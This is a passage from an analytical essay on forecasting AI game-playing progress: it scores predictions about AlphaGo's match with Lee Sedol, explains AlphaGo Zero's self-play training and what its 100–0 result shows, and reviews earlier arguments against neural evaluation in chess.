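The Brier score, used earlier for the 1997 odds, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Brundage's 65% forecast for AlphaGo scores (1 − 0.65)² ≈ 0.12, while a 5% forecast scores (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90. Some sites add the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every score, so scores from different sites may not be comparable.

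The square matters because it rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of p scores on average

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p = q, so a forecaster who wants a low average score should state exactly what they believe. No forecaster can reduce the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself.

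| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, at the low end of their range | AlphaGo wins the match | 5% | 0.90 |
| Superforecaster on Good Judgment Open | The same | 8% | 0.85 |
| Hajin Lee | The same | 50% | 0.25 |
| Metaculus crowd | The same | 64% | 0.13 |
| Good Judgment crowd, 8 March | The same | 65% | 0.12 |
| Brundage | The same | 65% | 0.12 |
| Brundage | Either side wins 4–1 or 5–0 | 90% | 0.01 |
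| Metaculus crowd, after game 2 | Lee wins a later game | 25% | 0.56 |

The professionals gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game, not the match. If the games were independent, its chance of winning the match would be below 1%. But if a professional meant that there was a 5% chance that AlphaGo had become far stronger than Lee, its chance of winning the match would also be about 5%, because the difference in strength would affect all five games. The table uses this more generous reading. Lee Sedol, Kang, Schaeffer, Yoo, Cauwet and Teytaud gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can only count as right or wrong, though the reasoning of Yoo, Cauwet and Teytaud was probably the best.

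Brundage's second forecast was bolder. Two equal players produce a score of 4–1 or 5–0 only 37.5% of the time, and a 90% chance of such a score requires one side to win about 89% of games. His forecast implied that the gap in strength was probably large, although he was much less sure which side was stronger.

### How much one match can show

A forecaster who gives an event a 65% chance, and is exactly right about the odds, should expect an average score of 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.23. Brundage's 0.12 was therefore partly luck, and he took little credit for it, noting that many people had expected AlphaGo to win. A year later he made about a dozen forecasts for 2017, including a 90% chance that no human would beat a version of AlphaGo like the one that played in Seoul. That forecast came true, but his average score across all of them was 0.22, which he called "slightly better than chance".

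One match is very little evidence of whether a forecaster at 65% is better than one at 50%, because AlphaGo's win was only 1.3 times as likely under the first forecast. The win was 13 times as likely under a 65% forecast as under a 5% one, which is substantial evidence against the professionals' view of this match. It is weaker evidence against their judgement in general, because events that even a perfect forecaster puts at 5% will happen about one time in twenty. The number of professionals who were wrong adds little to this evidence, since they had all studied the same five games and made the same assumption about them.

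Fan Hui's defeat surprised the forecasting crowds more than Lee's did. The Metaculus question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* opened in December 2015, before the public knew about AlphaGo. The forecast rose from roughly 20% to 90% by the time the question closed on 1 March 2016, a week before the match in Seoul.

### Insiders and outsiders

DeepMind's staff had information that outsiders lacked, but it is not clear that their forecasts were much better than the crowd's. The press material of 22 February lists questions that the organisers expected from journalists, and one of them gives DeepMind's expected chance of winning as 50:50. That scores 0.25, worse than the crowd's 0.12, although a line in a working document may not reflect what the researchers believed. The 94% chance implied by Silver's reasoning would score 0.004, but it comes from his later account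 and was not the whole team's forecast.

Among outsiders, Go professionals and forum members predicted the match less accurately than the crowds on general forecasting sites, probably because they knew the October games so well. CutFirstThinkLater thought that many people on BitBet knew nothing about Go and were simply trusting Google. Trust in Google was a crude reason, but it reflected the fact that a rich company with a fast-improving program had chosen to play this match. Hajin Lee, who had heard more about AlphaGo than most Go players, gave it a better chance than they did.

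Recent AI forecasts show a similar advantage for people close to the work. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were close to the results for most of the 2025 benchmarks it checked.

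## Testing whether human games were needed: AlphaGo Zero

The versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol began by imitating human players. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero to find out whether a Go program needed human games. It started from random moves and learned only by playing itself.

### What people expected

Hassabis announced the plan on 10 March 2016, the morning after AlphaGo's first win over Lee. In Byford's interview *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*, he said DeepMind would try in the next few months to train the program "completely from self-play". He thought this would work because a DeepMind program had already learned Atari games by starting with random actions. He expected Go to be harder, since most Atari games award points all the time, whereas a Go player gets a single result after a hundred or more moves and has to work out which of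 them mattered. He guessed that training would take "maybe a few months" and said leaving out the human games would not have made AlphaGo stronger.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, was more doubtful. He said that AlphaGo would probably take much longer to learn without a head start and might never beat the best human. Zimmerman's *What next for the computer Go program?* quotes this from a news report, probably Gibney's *What Google's winning Go algorithm will do next* (2016).

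Silver recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had given the experiment even odds. He thought self-play alone might work but wasn't confident that it could match the earlier versions. He had thought of the algorithm on his honeymoon, before the match against Lee in Seoul, but the team was too busy preparing for the match to try it. He recalled these odds about three years after the experiment, and a success sounds more impressive if it was a gamble, so he may have remembered more doubt than he felt. Bengio, however, expressed his doubts at the time.

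There were good reasons to doubt that self-play alone would be enough. Two earlier Go programs that learned by self-play, NeuroGo and Silver's RLGO, had reached only a weak amateur level. Self-play had produced strong programs for backgammon, checkers and Othello, but their programmers had chosen which features of the position the programs would use. Earlier research also suggested that such training could cycle instead of making progress, because a program may forget how to handle positions it no longer meets. But self-play had already made AlphaGo Fan's policy network stronger and supplied all the games used to train its value network.

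Silver said he saw little value in an experiment that he was 95% confident would succeed. This is consistent with information theory, in which a yes-or-no experiment with a probability p of success yields on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits of information, or 1 bit at even odds and 0.29 at 95%. But this preference also makes a laboratory's results look less predictable than those of its field as a whole. If researchers choose experiments that are as likely to fail as to succeed, and outsiders hear mainly about the successes, the outsiders will keep being surprised.

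### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network where AlphaGo Fan used two. The network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s).

The first output, p, gives a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing. The second, v, predicts the winner on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The input contains only the stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus the colour of the player to move. The program needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating some positions.

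At first the network's weights are random, so both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats four steps, which Silver and colleagues describe in detail.

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 trials of Monte Carlo tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The trials follow nearly the same rule as AlphaGo Fan's, favouring moves with good results so far, a high p and few visits. At the edge of the tree the program uses v as its estimate and plays no rollouts.
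2. **Play.** The share of trials that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves the program picks at random according to π, so that the games differ. After that it plays the move with the most trials. It also mixes some random noise into p at the current position, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network had dismissed.
3. **Record the result.** At the end of the game, the program stores every position with its π and with z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
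4. **Train.** The training procedure adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The improved network then guides the next games.

Training works because π is usually a better guide to good moves than p. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.05 because it seems to throw stones away, but the search finds that the move captures a large group and spends 800 of its 1,600 trials on it. Then π for that move is 0.5, and training pushes the network's probability towards that. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better guess and can spend its trials looking further ahead. Even the final network was much stronger with search. It was rated at 3,055 without any search, above Fan Hui, and at 5,185 with five seconds of search a move.

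The training procedure minimises a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

- The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. If the player wins (z = 1), a prediction of v = 0.5 costs 0.25 and a prediction of −0.5 costs 2.25.
- The second term, a sum over all moves, penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. If the search divides its trials 70% to 30% between two moves, the term is 0.69 when the network says 50–50 and falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network also says 70–30.
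- The third term adds up the squares of all the network's weights, θ, and multiplies the total by c = 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which helps to stop the network from memorising its training games.

DeepMind also tested each new network before using it to generate games. The new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. A network no better than the current best would pass this test only about 2% of the time.

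AlphaGo Zero did have some knowledge of Go. The researchers gave it the rules and a scoring method, used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position gives an equivalent one, and chose a kind of network suited to a grid. They also tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run. DeepMind's published training times cover single runs of the finished method and exclude the time spent developing it.

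### The results, and how much 100–0 can show

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Silver and colleagues call this surprising, since AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero played the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour time limits, and won 100–0. It used 4 TPUs during the games and AlphaGo Lee used 48, so extra computing power during play doesn't explain the win.

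Hassabis was right that the method would work, but it took far less time than he expected. The short training time depended on playing many games at once. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, a single machine playing one game at a time would have needed about nine years. His remark about strength is harder to judge because he was talking about the algorithm AlphaGo used in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero used a different one.

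Nature received the paper on 7 April 2017, according to the journal's dates as copied into the Go forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released*. DeepMind therefore had the method and results worth submitting no more than thirteen months after Hassabis's interview. In the same thread, forum member pookpooi wrote that in 2014 nobody could have imagined programs getting ten stones stronger in three years. Bostrom's trend of one dan a year would have made them three stones stronger.

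A score of 100–0 looks like a precise measurement of a huge gap, but it sets only a lower limit. As with the 5–0 against Fan Hui, the Elo formula gives no finite difference, so the gap has to come from asking which differences could plausibly produce such a result. If AlphaGo Zero's chance of winning each game was p and the games were independent, the chance of 100 straight wins was p¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

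p = 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.9705,

and the corresponding difference is 400 × log₁₀(0.9705 / 0.0295) ≈ 607 Elo points. At 95% confidence, then, AlphaGo Zero was at least about 600 points stronger. The score gives no upper limit.

| True difference in Elo | Chance of winning one game | Chance of 100–0 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.007% |
| 600 | 96.9% | 4% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 73% |
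| 2,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Even the lower limit assumes that the games were independent. Two programs can repeat the same opening and the same mistake, and a hundred games then provide less information than a hundred independent ones. If they were equivalent to only twenty independent games, the limit would drop to about 320 points. The gap also measures how much stronger AlphaGo Zero was than AlphaGo Lee in particular, and one program's lead over a related program tends to shrink when both play humans.

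The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games. The resulting program was rated 5,185, which was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. This difference is not an estimate of the gap in the 100–0 match, because the smaller program from the first run played that match. The larger program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Because Master won some games, this score gives both an upper and a lower bound on the rating difference. The best estimate is 363 points, with a 95% range of about 250 to 490.

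DeepMind reported no games between AlphaGo Zero and a person, so Master also provides the best basis for comparing AlphaGo Zero with human players. By the same calculation as above, Master's 60–0 online record puts it at least 516 points above the professionals it played, if they are treated as one opponent. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than Master, though perhaps by less than 363 points when measured against humans.

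Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017) credited AlphaGo Zero with strategies that human players had never discovered in thousands of years. The evidence in the AlphaGo Zero paper is narrower and mostly concerns joseki, the standard corner sequences. The program found several that professionals use and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. After three hours of training it chased captures like a beginner, and after nineteen it played for territory and influence. It understood ladders only much later, though they are among the first things people learn, so knowing how people learn Go would not have helped much in predicting which skills the program would learn first.

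### Comparison with a network trained on human games

To see what the human games contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to predict moves in the KGS games. It correctly predicted 60.4% of moves in games it was not trained on, compared with 57.0% for AlphaGo Fan's network. It also played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training.

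The researchers then tested the networks on professional games. The last column gives the mean squared error in predicting the winner. Lower is better, and always predicting an even game would score 0.25.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

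In their manuscript, Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting the outcome of professional games, but their figures show it was worse. The figures fit the rest of the experiment better, because a program that judges positions more accurately should also play better.

Players that predicted human moves more accurately were not always stronger. In DeepMind's 2014 tests, each larger network predicted more human moves and won more games, but in the AlphaGo Zero tests, the stronger player predicted fewer. Tian and Zhu had already found that average accuracy was a poor guide to playing strength, though both of the networks they compared had learned from human games.

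AlphaGo Zero's network predicted about half of professional moves without having seen a human game. The stronger 40-day network agreed with professionals more often than the 3-day one, so the program did not move steadily further from human play as it got stronger. Silver and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different" from human play is therefore only partly right.

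The computer scientist Satinder Singh drew a broader conclusion in an article that accompanied the paper. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), he wrote that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning can far outdo systems that depend on what human experts know. The comparison supports this for Go, but it was not an even contest between two kinds of data:

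- AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games. The KGS collection that DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Fan contained 160,000.
- For each position, the human-trained network saw only the move that somebody had played, whereas AlphaGo Zero saw how its search had divided its trials among all the moves.
- To keep the human-trained network from memorising results, the researchers gave the winner-prediction term of its loss only a hundredth of the usual weight.
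- The KGS players were amateurs, so the network was imitating people much weaker than Lee Sedol.

These are disadvantages of human data, since nobody can get another five million games between strong players on demand. But the experiment compared copying humans with self-play. It did not test whether a program that starts by copying humans and then plays itself ends up weaker than one that learns from self-play alone.

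### Can self-play correct its own errors?

On the podcast, Silver explained the result by starting with AlphaGo's delusions. He said that errors came from the human data, the search and the learning algorithm, and that the only way to remove them all was to let the system correct itself. When a program evaluates a position as winning and then loses, the loss is evidence that the evaluation was wrong, and training on the result makes later evaluations more accurate. Silver reasoned that if a program could correct a champion's errors this way, it could also start from random play, correct the much cruder errors there, and keep improving.

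Lex Fridman, the host, asked whether correcting one error could create others. Silver agreed that it does, but said that in two-player games like Go the process still leads towards perfect play if the program can represent every position separately, as in a table. AlphaGo Zero cannot do this. Silver put the number of Go positions at 10¹⁷⁰, whereas the network from the three-day run has about 23 million weights, by a count based on its published design. The network has to treat many positions alike, so correcting its evaluation of one can worsen its evaluation of another. The mathematical result makes steady improvement plausible, but only experiments can show whether a real network improves. In DeepMind's runs, the network improved without the swings that earlier research had led people to fear.

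Self-play may also miss errors that both sides share. If both wrongly treat a group of stones as safe, neither tries to capture it. The group is still on the board when the game ends, so the scoring method used in training counts it as alive, which confirms the mistake. One side has to try the capture to expose the error, which is one reason to add random noise to the search. Resigning creates a similar problem, because resigning a winnable game hides the fact that it could have been won. DeepMind therefore made the program play 10% of its games to the end, and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were mistaken.

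Master's record is some evidence about what caused the delusions. Master started from human games but then trained with the same self-play algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. If it had still lost one game in five to delusions, as Silver estimated for the version in Seoul, its chance of winning 60 games in a row would have been 0.8⁶⁰, or less than two in a million. Some delusions could have remained, because the professionals played online and may not have known how to provoke them. But the record suggests that better training had removed most of the exploitable ones while the program still depended on human data. This supports Silver's view that repeated self-play corrects errors, and weakens the idea that human games were the main cause of the delusions.

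Silver also made a testable prediction, which *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* quotes at length. He said that if somebody later ran AlphaZero with more computing power, it would beat the existing version 100–0. A couple of years after that, a still larger run would beat that one 100–0, and so on for at least his lifetime. This is a bold forecast because a 100–0 score is more likely than not only when the stronger version leads by about 860 Elo points. However, it only tests whether each version is stronger than the last. A new version could win every game against an old one while both still misjudged the same rare positions.

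### Human data, network design and search

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in several ways, so the 100–0 result cannot show how much of the improvement came from dropping the human games. In their announcement, Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit to the new learning algorithm and said the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". DeepMind's own tests suggest that the network's design also mattered a great deal.

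AlphaGo Lee's two networks each had 12 convolutional layers. The AlphaGo Zero network trained for three days had 39 layers before its outputs, arranged in residual blocks, a design that had recently improved image recognition. Each block adds its output to its input, so it only has to learn a correction to that input, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

Silver and colleagues compared four designs, using either residual or plain networks and either combining the two outputs in one network or giving each its own. They trained all four on the same two million self-play games and used AlphaGo Zero's search with each. The residual design added over 600 Elo points. Combining the outputs added around 600 more, although it slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction. Part of this gain came from speed, since the program ran only one network per position. The researchers thought it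 mattered more that learning two tasks together forced the network to find features useful for both.

Those gains add up to about 1,200 points, nearly the whole 1,446-point difference between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero. But all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had generated, so even the oldest design benefited from the new algorithm. The ratings also came from games among closely related players, and such games exaggerate differences. The gains therefore don't show that network design explains almost all of the improvement. Another researcher, Tristan Cazenave, had tried a form of residual network in Go at about the same time. His network, trained only on existing games and with a single output for moves, reached amateur dan level.

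The ratings of the successive versions give another way to divide the gain.

| Step | What changed | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee to Master | Network design, learning algorithm and most of the search | 1,119 |
| Master to AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No human games, handcrafted inputs or rollouts | 327 |

By this measure, more than three-quarters of the improvement came while DeepMind was still using human games. The remaining 327 points reflect three changes together, and the two programs may also have trained for different lengths of time. Human games could have held Master back, made no difference, or helped a little while something else in AlphaGo Zero made up for their absence. To find out which, DeepMind would have had to train two otherwise identical programs on the same number of self-play games, starting one from random weights and the other from human games. The published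 results show that human games were unnecessary, but are only weak evidence that they were harmful.

The effect of the changed search is even less clear, because no published test isolates it. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts, and it used search to produce training targets as well as to choose moves. In 2015, AlphaGo Fan won at least 95% of its games against a version without rollouts, a difference of more than 500 Elo points. With a better network to judge positions, AlphaGo Zero no longer needed rollouts to beat every earlier version, but a forecaster who relied on the AlphaGo Fan test would have expected dropping them to make it much weaker.

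## Examining the case against neural evaluation in chess

AlphaGo Zero's success in Go left open whether the same method would work in chess. Chess programs were already far stronger than any human, and many of their developers thought a neural network would only slow the programs down. They gave specific reasons in public, and later programs have tested nearly all of those reasons.

### What people wrote before December 2017

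The main objection was almost twenty years old. In 1999, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver argued in *KnightCap* that a chess program has to search deeply and so evaluate a huge number of positions. Each evaluation therefore had to take little computation, they said, which ruled out neural networks.

AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui revived the question. On 4 February 2016, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow guessed in *Go Google Go*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that AlphaGo's approach "would fail miserably for Chess", though he said he would love to see somebody try it. Later that year, David, Netanyahu and Wolf wrote in *DeepChess* (2016) that Monte Carlo search was "not applicable to chess". They had just built a chess program around a neural network, so they did not object to networks in general.

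The longest discussion took place on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. A member who used the name melajara, in *Is AlphaGo approach unsuitable to chess?*, asked why nobody was trying DeepMind's method. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the question to 27 May 2017, the day AlphaGo completed its 3–0 win over Ke Jie. Most of the replies were sceptical:

- Daniel José, who wrote the chess program Andscacs, said that tactics matter more in chess than in Go and that specialised algorithms handled them very well. He added, "who knows if something can be achieved".
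- CheckersGuy guessed that networks were still too slow on current hardware, and wondered what they could add to evaluation functions that already worked well.
- Jonathan Rosenthal, who had adapted a neural chess program's ideas to Go for his bachelor's thesis, did not believe that AlphaGo's kind of search would ever be a good idea in chess.
- lucasart called replacing the search with a neural network "totally hopeless for chess".
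- kbhearn thought it was impossible to say, because nobody had put in the effort. Existing methods worked so well that programmers had little reason to try anything else.

The clearest dissent came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and had guessed "maybe ten years" for Go. On 14 November 2017, three weeks before DeepMind published AlphaZero's results, Coulom wrote in *Neural networks for chess position evaluation* that he was convinced a network could learn to evaluate positions considerably better than any hand-written function. He expected it to be much slower and found it hard to predict whether it could compete. He thought the best approach was to train a network for both moves and values, as DeepMind had done in Go, and use it in a very selective Monte Carlo tree search, which is essentially how AlphaZero works.

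Another programmer, Daniel Shawul, later wrote in *Google's AlphaGo team has been working on chess* that Coulom's questions had made him suspicious. But the AlphaGo Zero paper, published four weeks before Coulom's post, was reason enough to ask about chess.

Silver and colleagues describe the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess as "widely held". They cite only a 2012 master's thesis and the DeepChess paper, but the forum discussions support their description. David and colleagues, Rosenthal and lucasart made the most categorical denials, all of which were about replacing the search. People who doubted neural evaluation mostly made the much weaker claim that it was too slow for now. None of them gave a date or a probability, so their forecasts cannot be scored the way forecasts for the Lee Sedol match can.

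There was also a public clue that DeepMind might be working on chess. melajara pointed out that Matthew Lai, who had written the best-known neural chess program, now worked there. Bojun Guo replied that if the method came close to the top chess programs, DeepMind had probably tried it already. He seems to have taken the lack of news as a bad sign, but DeepMind had kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret for more than three months. Lai later co-authored the AlphaZero paper.

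### Four programs that learned to evaluate

The sceptics could point to two decades of learning programs that had never played as well as the best conventional ones. These four were the best known.

| Program | What it learned | Speed | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess, mid-1990s | A neural network with 175 hand-designed inputs | Evaluation about 100 times slower than a fast weighted sum | Won about 13% of games against GNU Chess at equal search depth |
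| KnightCap, 1999 | The weights in a weighted sum, later with 5,872 features | About 10 times slower than the program Crafty | 2,150 on an internet server, human master level |
| Giraffe, 2015 | A neural network with 363 inputs | Less than 10 times slower than the best programs | About International Master level, or 2,400 |
| DeepChess, 2016 | A neural network that compares two positions | Evaluation 4 times slower than that of the program Falcon | Level with Falcon |

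NeuroChess had the worst results. *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes how Thrun trained it partly on grandmaster games and partly on games against itself. It developed a habit of moving its queen to the centre in the first few moves. Grandmasters usually put the queen there only when it is safe, so the network learned to associate a central queen with winning without learning why. More self-play removed the habit but greatly lengthened the training. This was an early sign that human games could mislead a program as well as help it.

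KnightCap is weaker evidence about neural networks than it might seem. Silver and colleagues say it used one, but Baxter and colleagues describe its evaluation as linear, meaning a weighted sum of the usual kind. The program learned only the weights. It started with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else, and its rating rose from 1,650 to 2,150 in 308 internet games. The learned weights also did slightly better than weights the programmers had chosen by hand.

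Self-play, however, worked badly for KnightCap. A version that trained for 600 games against itself scored only 11% against the version that had trained online. A program that always picks the same move in the same position keeps playing nearly the same game, so it learns little. The experiment was tiny, so it was weak evidence against self-play in chess. AlphaZero added randomness to its choice of moves and played 44 million training games.

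*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), written for a master's degree at Imperial College London, came closest to AlphaZero's method. The network started with rough piece values and learned the rest from self-play. In each round of training, the program took 256 positions from earlier computer games, made a random move in each to add variety, and played on against itself for 12 moves. If its evaluation changed along the way, the earlier evaluation had probably been wrong, so training moved it towards the later ones. Changes soon after the starting position counted more than later ones.

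After 72 hours on a 20-core machine, Giraffe's score on a test of strategic understanding had risen from about 6,000 to 9,500 out of 15,000. Lai judged its evaluation at least comparable with those of the top programs. But the whole program was rated about 800 points below the best ones, which he put above 3,200. He warned that ratings for humans and computers are hard to compare at that level.

Programmers took Giraffe seriously. In the TalkChess thread *New Giraffe (Sept 8)*, Dann Corbit called Lai's paper the most interesting neural approach to chess he had read. Henk, a more doubtful member, asked Lai in the same thread how long he would have to wait for a rating above 3,000. AlphaZero was well past that level a little over two years later.

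David and colleagues trained DeepChess on pairs of positions, one from a game White had won and one from a game White had lost, to tell which was which. It beat Crafty 59–41 and was nearly even with Falcon, at 51.5–48.5. Their claim that it matched state-of-the-art programs goes too far, because Falcon and Crafty were respected but not the leading programs. According to Lai, the two strongest in 2015 were Stockfish and Komodo.

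The record was therefore as disappointing as the sceptics said, but it was improving. In the mid-1990s a network was about a hundred times slower than a hand-written evaluation and gave worse results even at equal search depth. By 2016 DeepChess was only four times slower than its rival and evaluated positions better. The programs and opponents differ too much to fit a trend line, but both changes favoured networks.

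### How much did slow evaluation cost?

A slower evaluation reduces the number of positions a program can search. Whether this is worth it depends on how much better each evaluation is. As a rough model, the network changes the program's rating by

D = Q − k × log₂ s,

where Q is the gain in Elo points when both versions search the same number of positions, s is how many times slower the network version is, and k is what a doubling of speed is worth.

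All three numbers can be estimated from tests that Peter Österlund posted in the TalkChess thread, starting on 31 May 2017. He put Giraffe's network into his own chess program, Texel, and played this version against the normal one. The version with the network searched about a tenth as many positions a second. The times in the table are for a whole game, with a small addition for each move.

| Conditions | Games | Rating of the network version compared with normal Texel |
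|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds each | 438 | −358 |
| 60 seconds each | 406 | −255 |
| 60 seconds for the network version, 6 for normal Texel | 1,396 | +118 |
| 500,000 positions a move each | 2,066 | +104 |

With ten times as much time, the network version searched about as many positions as normal Texel, so Q was about 118 points. At equal time it was 358 points weaker, so being ten times slower lowered its strength by 476 points. A tenfold slowdown is about 3.3 doublings, which makes k about 143 points per doubling. The network would have broken even at s = 2^(118/143) ≈ 1.8, so it had to become five or six times faster.

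CheckersGuy was therefore right about the hardware and software of 2017, but wrong to question what a network could add. Österlund estimated that Giraffe's network would be about as good as Stockfish's evaluation if it could run as fast as Texel's. The estimate was rough, because he assumed that half of Texel's 250-point deficit to Stockfish came from its evaluation. But it meant that one student's network might already evaluate positions as well as the strongest program did.

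Österlund also tried the reverse, putting Texel's evaluation into Giraffe. lucasart had predicted that a normal evaluation would make Giraffe much stronger. The change made the program about four times faster and let it look three moves deeper, counting each side's move separately, but over 16,172 games the difference was only three points. Giraffe's search was unusual, and Österlund suspected that tactical blunders decided many of the games. How much a slow network weakened a program depended on the search around it.

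It also depended on the time limit. In Österlund's tests, the network's deficit shrank by about 100 points when both sides had ten times as long. In half-hour games, DeepChess was level with Falcon despite being four times slower. With four times as much time, it won 63.5–36.5, a lead of 96 points. By the formula, a doubling was worth only 43 points there. With only 100 games, however, the true lead could be anywhere from about 30 to 170 points. If doublings are worth less in longer games, they should also be worth less on faster computers, so a network with the same relative speed would become more competitive as computers get faster.

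### Tactics and depth

The second argument was that chess positions are too sensitive to small changes for a neural network to evaluate them well. Rasmus Althoff wrote in melajara's thread that "one piece one square further can decide everything," whereas networks tend to give similar answers for similar inputs. Thrun had made the same point about NeuroChess, which is why the program used hand-designed inputs instead of a plain description of the board.

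NeuroChess's results show how much search depth mattered. It won 316 of 2,400 games against GNU Chess when both programs looked two moves ahead, but only 11 when GNU Chess looked four moves ahead and NeuroChess looked two. KnightCap easily beat versions of Crafty that could search no deeper than it did, but faster programs routinely beat it decisively. Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluation could fix this, because the evaluation would have to predict tactics without looking ahead. They saw more potential in a program that learned which moves to search.

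Lai tried this too, training a second network to estimate the probability that each move was the best. The best move was among its top three 70% of the time. The network made Giraffe 48 points stronger when its running time did not count, but only about 20 in practice, because it was too slow to use near the ends of the search. According to Brian Richardson in the same TalkChess discussion, Lai removed the network around October 2016.

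AlphaZero used the same idea with a much larger network. In their first published match, it searched 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, almost 900 times fewer, and did not lose a game. It could skip most of the search because its network was good at choosing which lines to examine. Coulom had expected something like this, arguing that a large network could recognize many tactics by itself, since AlphaGo's network played at a weak professional level without any search.

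Lai's choice of inputs shows how hard it was to tell in advance what a network could learn. He thought that a plain map of which piece stands on which square was unlikely to work well, because moving a bishop one square changes the map as much as moving it across the board. He gave Giraffe lists of coordinates and information about attacks and defences instead. DeepChess later did well with a plain map. AlphaZero also used maps of the pieces, but with a convolutional network, which takes into account which squares are adjacent.

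Deep search is still valuable in chess, as the sceptics believed. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second, and it is far stronger than AlphaZero's opponent was. But the sceptics were wrong to think that a neural network therefore couldn't help.

### Could a network beat decades of tuning?

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was hard to beat. Lai counted nine parts in it, many with their own refinements. When counting a queen's possible moves, for example, the program ignored squares that an enemy knight, bishop or rook controlled.

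The developers checked changes with Fishtest, a system that plays test games on volunteers' computers. Detecting a small improvement takes an enormous number of games. A gain of two Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to only 50.3%. In Stockfish's tests, 100,000 games give a margin of error of about one point. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so with 1,000 games it would be about ten points, too large to detect a two-point gain. Large-scale testing let the developers collect many small gains that nobody could have found by watching games.

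But tuning could only find the best weights for features that somebody had thought of, and a weighted sum is limited in how it combines them. For example, moving the king to the centre is often good in an endgame but very dangerous earlier. Programmers can handle this case by using different weights for different stages of the game, but they have to notice and encode each such interaction. A neural network can learn interactions that nobody has described.

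In August 2020 the Stockfish team added a neural evaluation and compared it with the hand-written one. In 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the gain as 93 rating points, with a margin of about two. A second test, with eight processor threads and longer games, showed a gain of 89. Both versions had the same time and ran on ordinary processors, so these results count against the objection about speed as well.

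The network's success depended partly on the old methods. The team trained it on evaluations of millions of positions from moderately deep searches, and at first those searches presumably used the hand-written function. If so, the network learned to estimate in one step a result that the old function could produce only with a search several moves deep.

### Monte Carlo tree search in chess

The sceptics had good evidence against Monte Carlo tree search. Silver and colleagues agree that earlier chess programs using it were much weaker than those using alpha-beta. David and colleagues explained why. If 29 of the opponent's 30 replies to a move lose and one wins, random play picks the winning reply only about 3% of the time, so the average result makes the move look excellent. Alpha-beta scores the move by the opponent's best reply and therefore rejects it.

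This argument applies to random playouts, which AlphaGo Zero had already dropped. Coulom pointed this out in November 2017 when another programmer, Michel, called tactics the Achilles heel of earlier attempts. Michel replied that he knew about the change, but that the method had also done badly in chess with an ordinary evaluation in place of playouts. He thought a high-quality network might make a difference. A good policy network also helps with the example above. If it gives the winning reply a probability of 40%, the search will try that reply almost at once, then try it more often because the results are good.

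Silver and colleagues suggest another reason why Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network, which sometimes makes large errors. Alpha-beta passes the highest evaluation up the tree, and this tends to be one that is too high by mistake. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so the errors partly cancel. If the evaluations of 100 equally good positions have independent errors of typically 0.1, their average will be off by about 0.01, but the highest will be too high by about 0.25.

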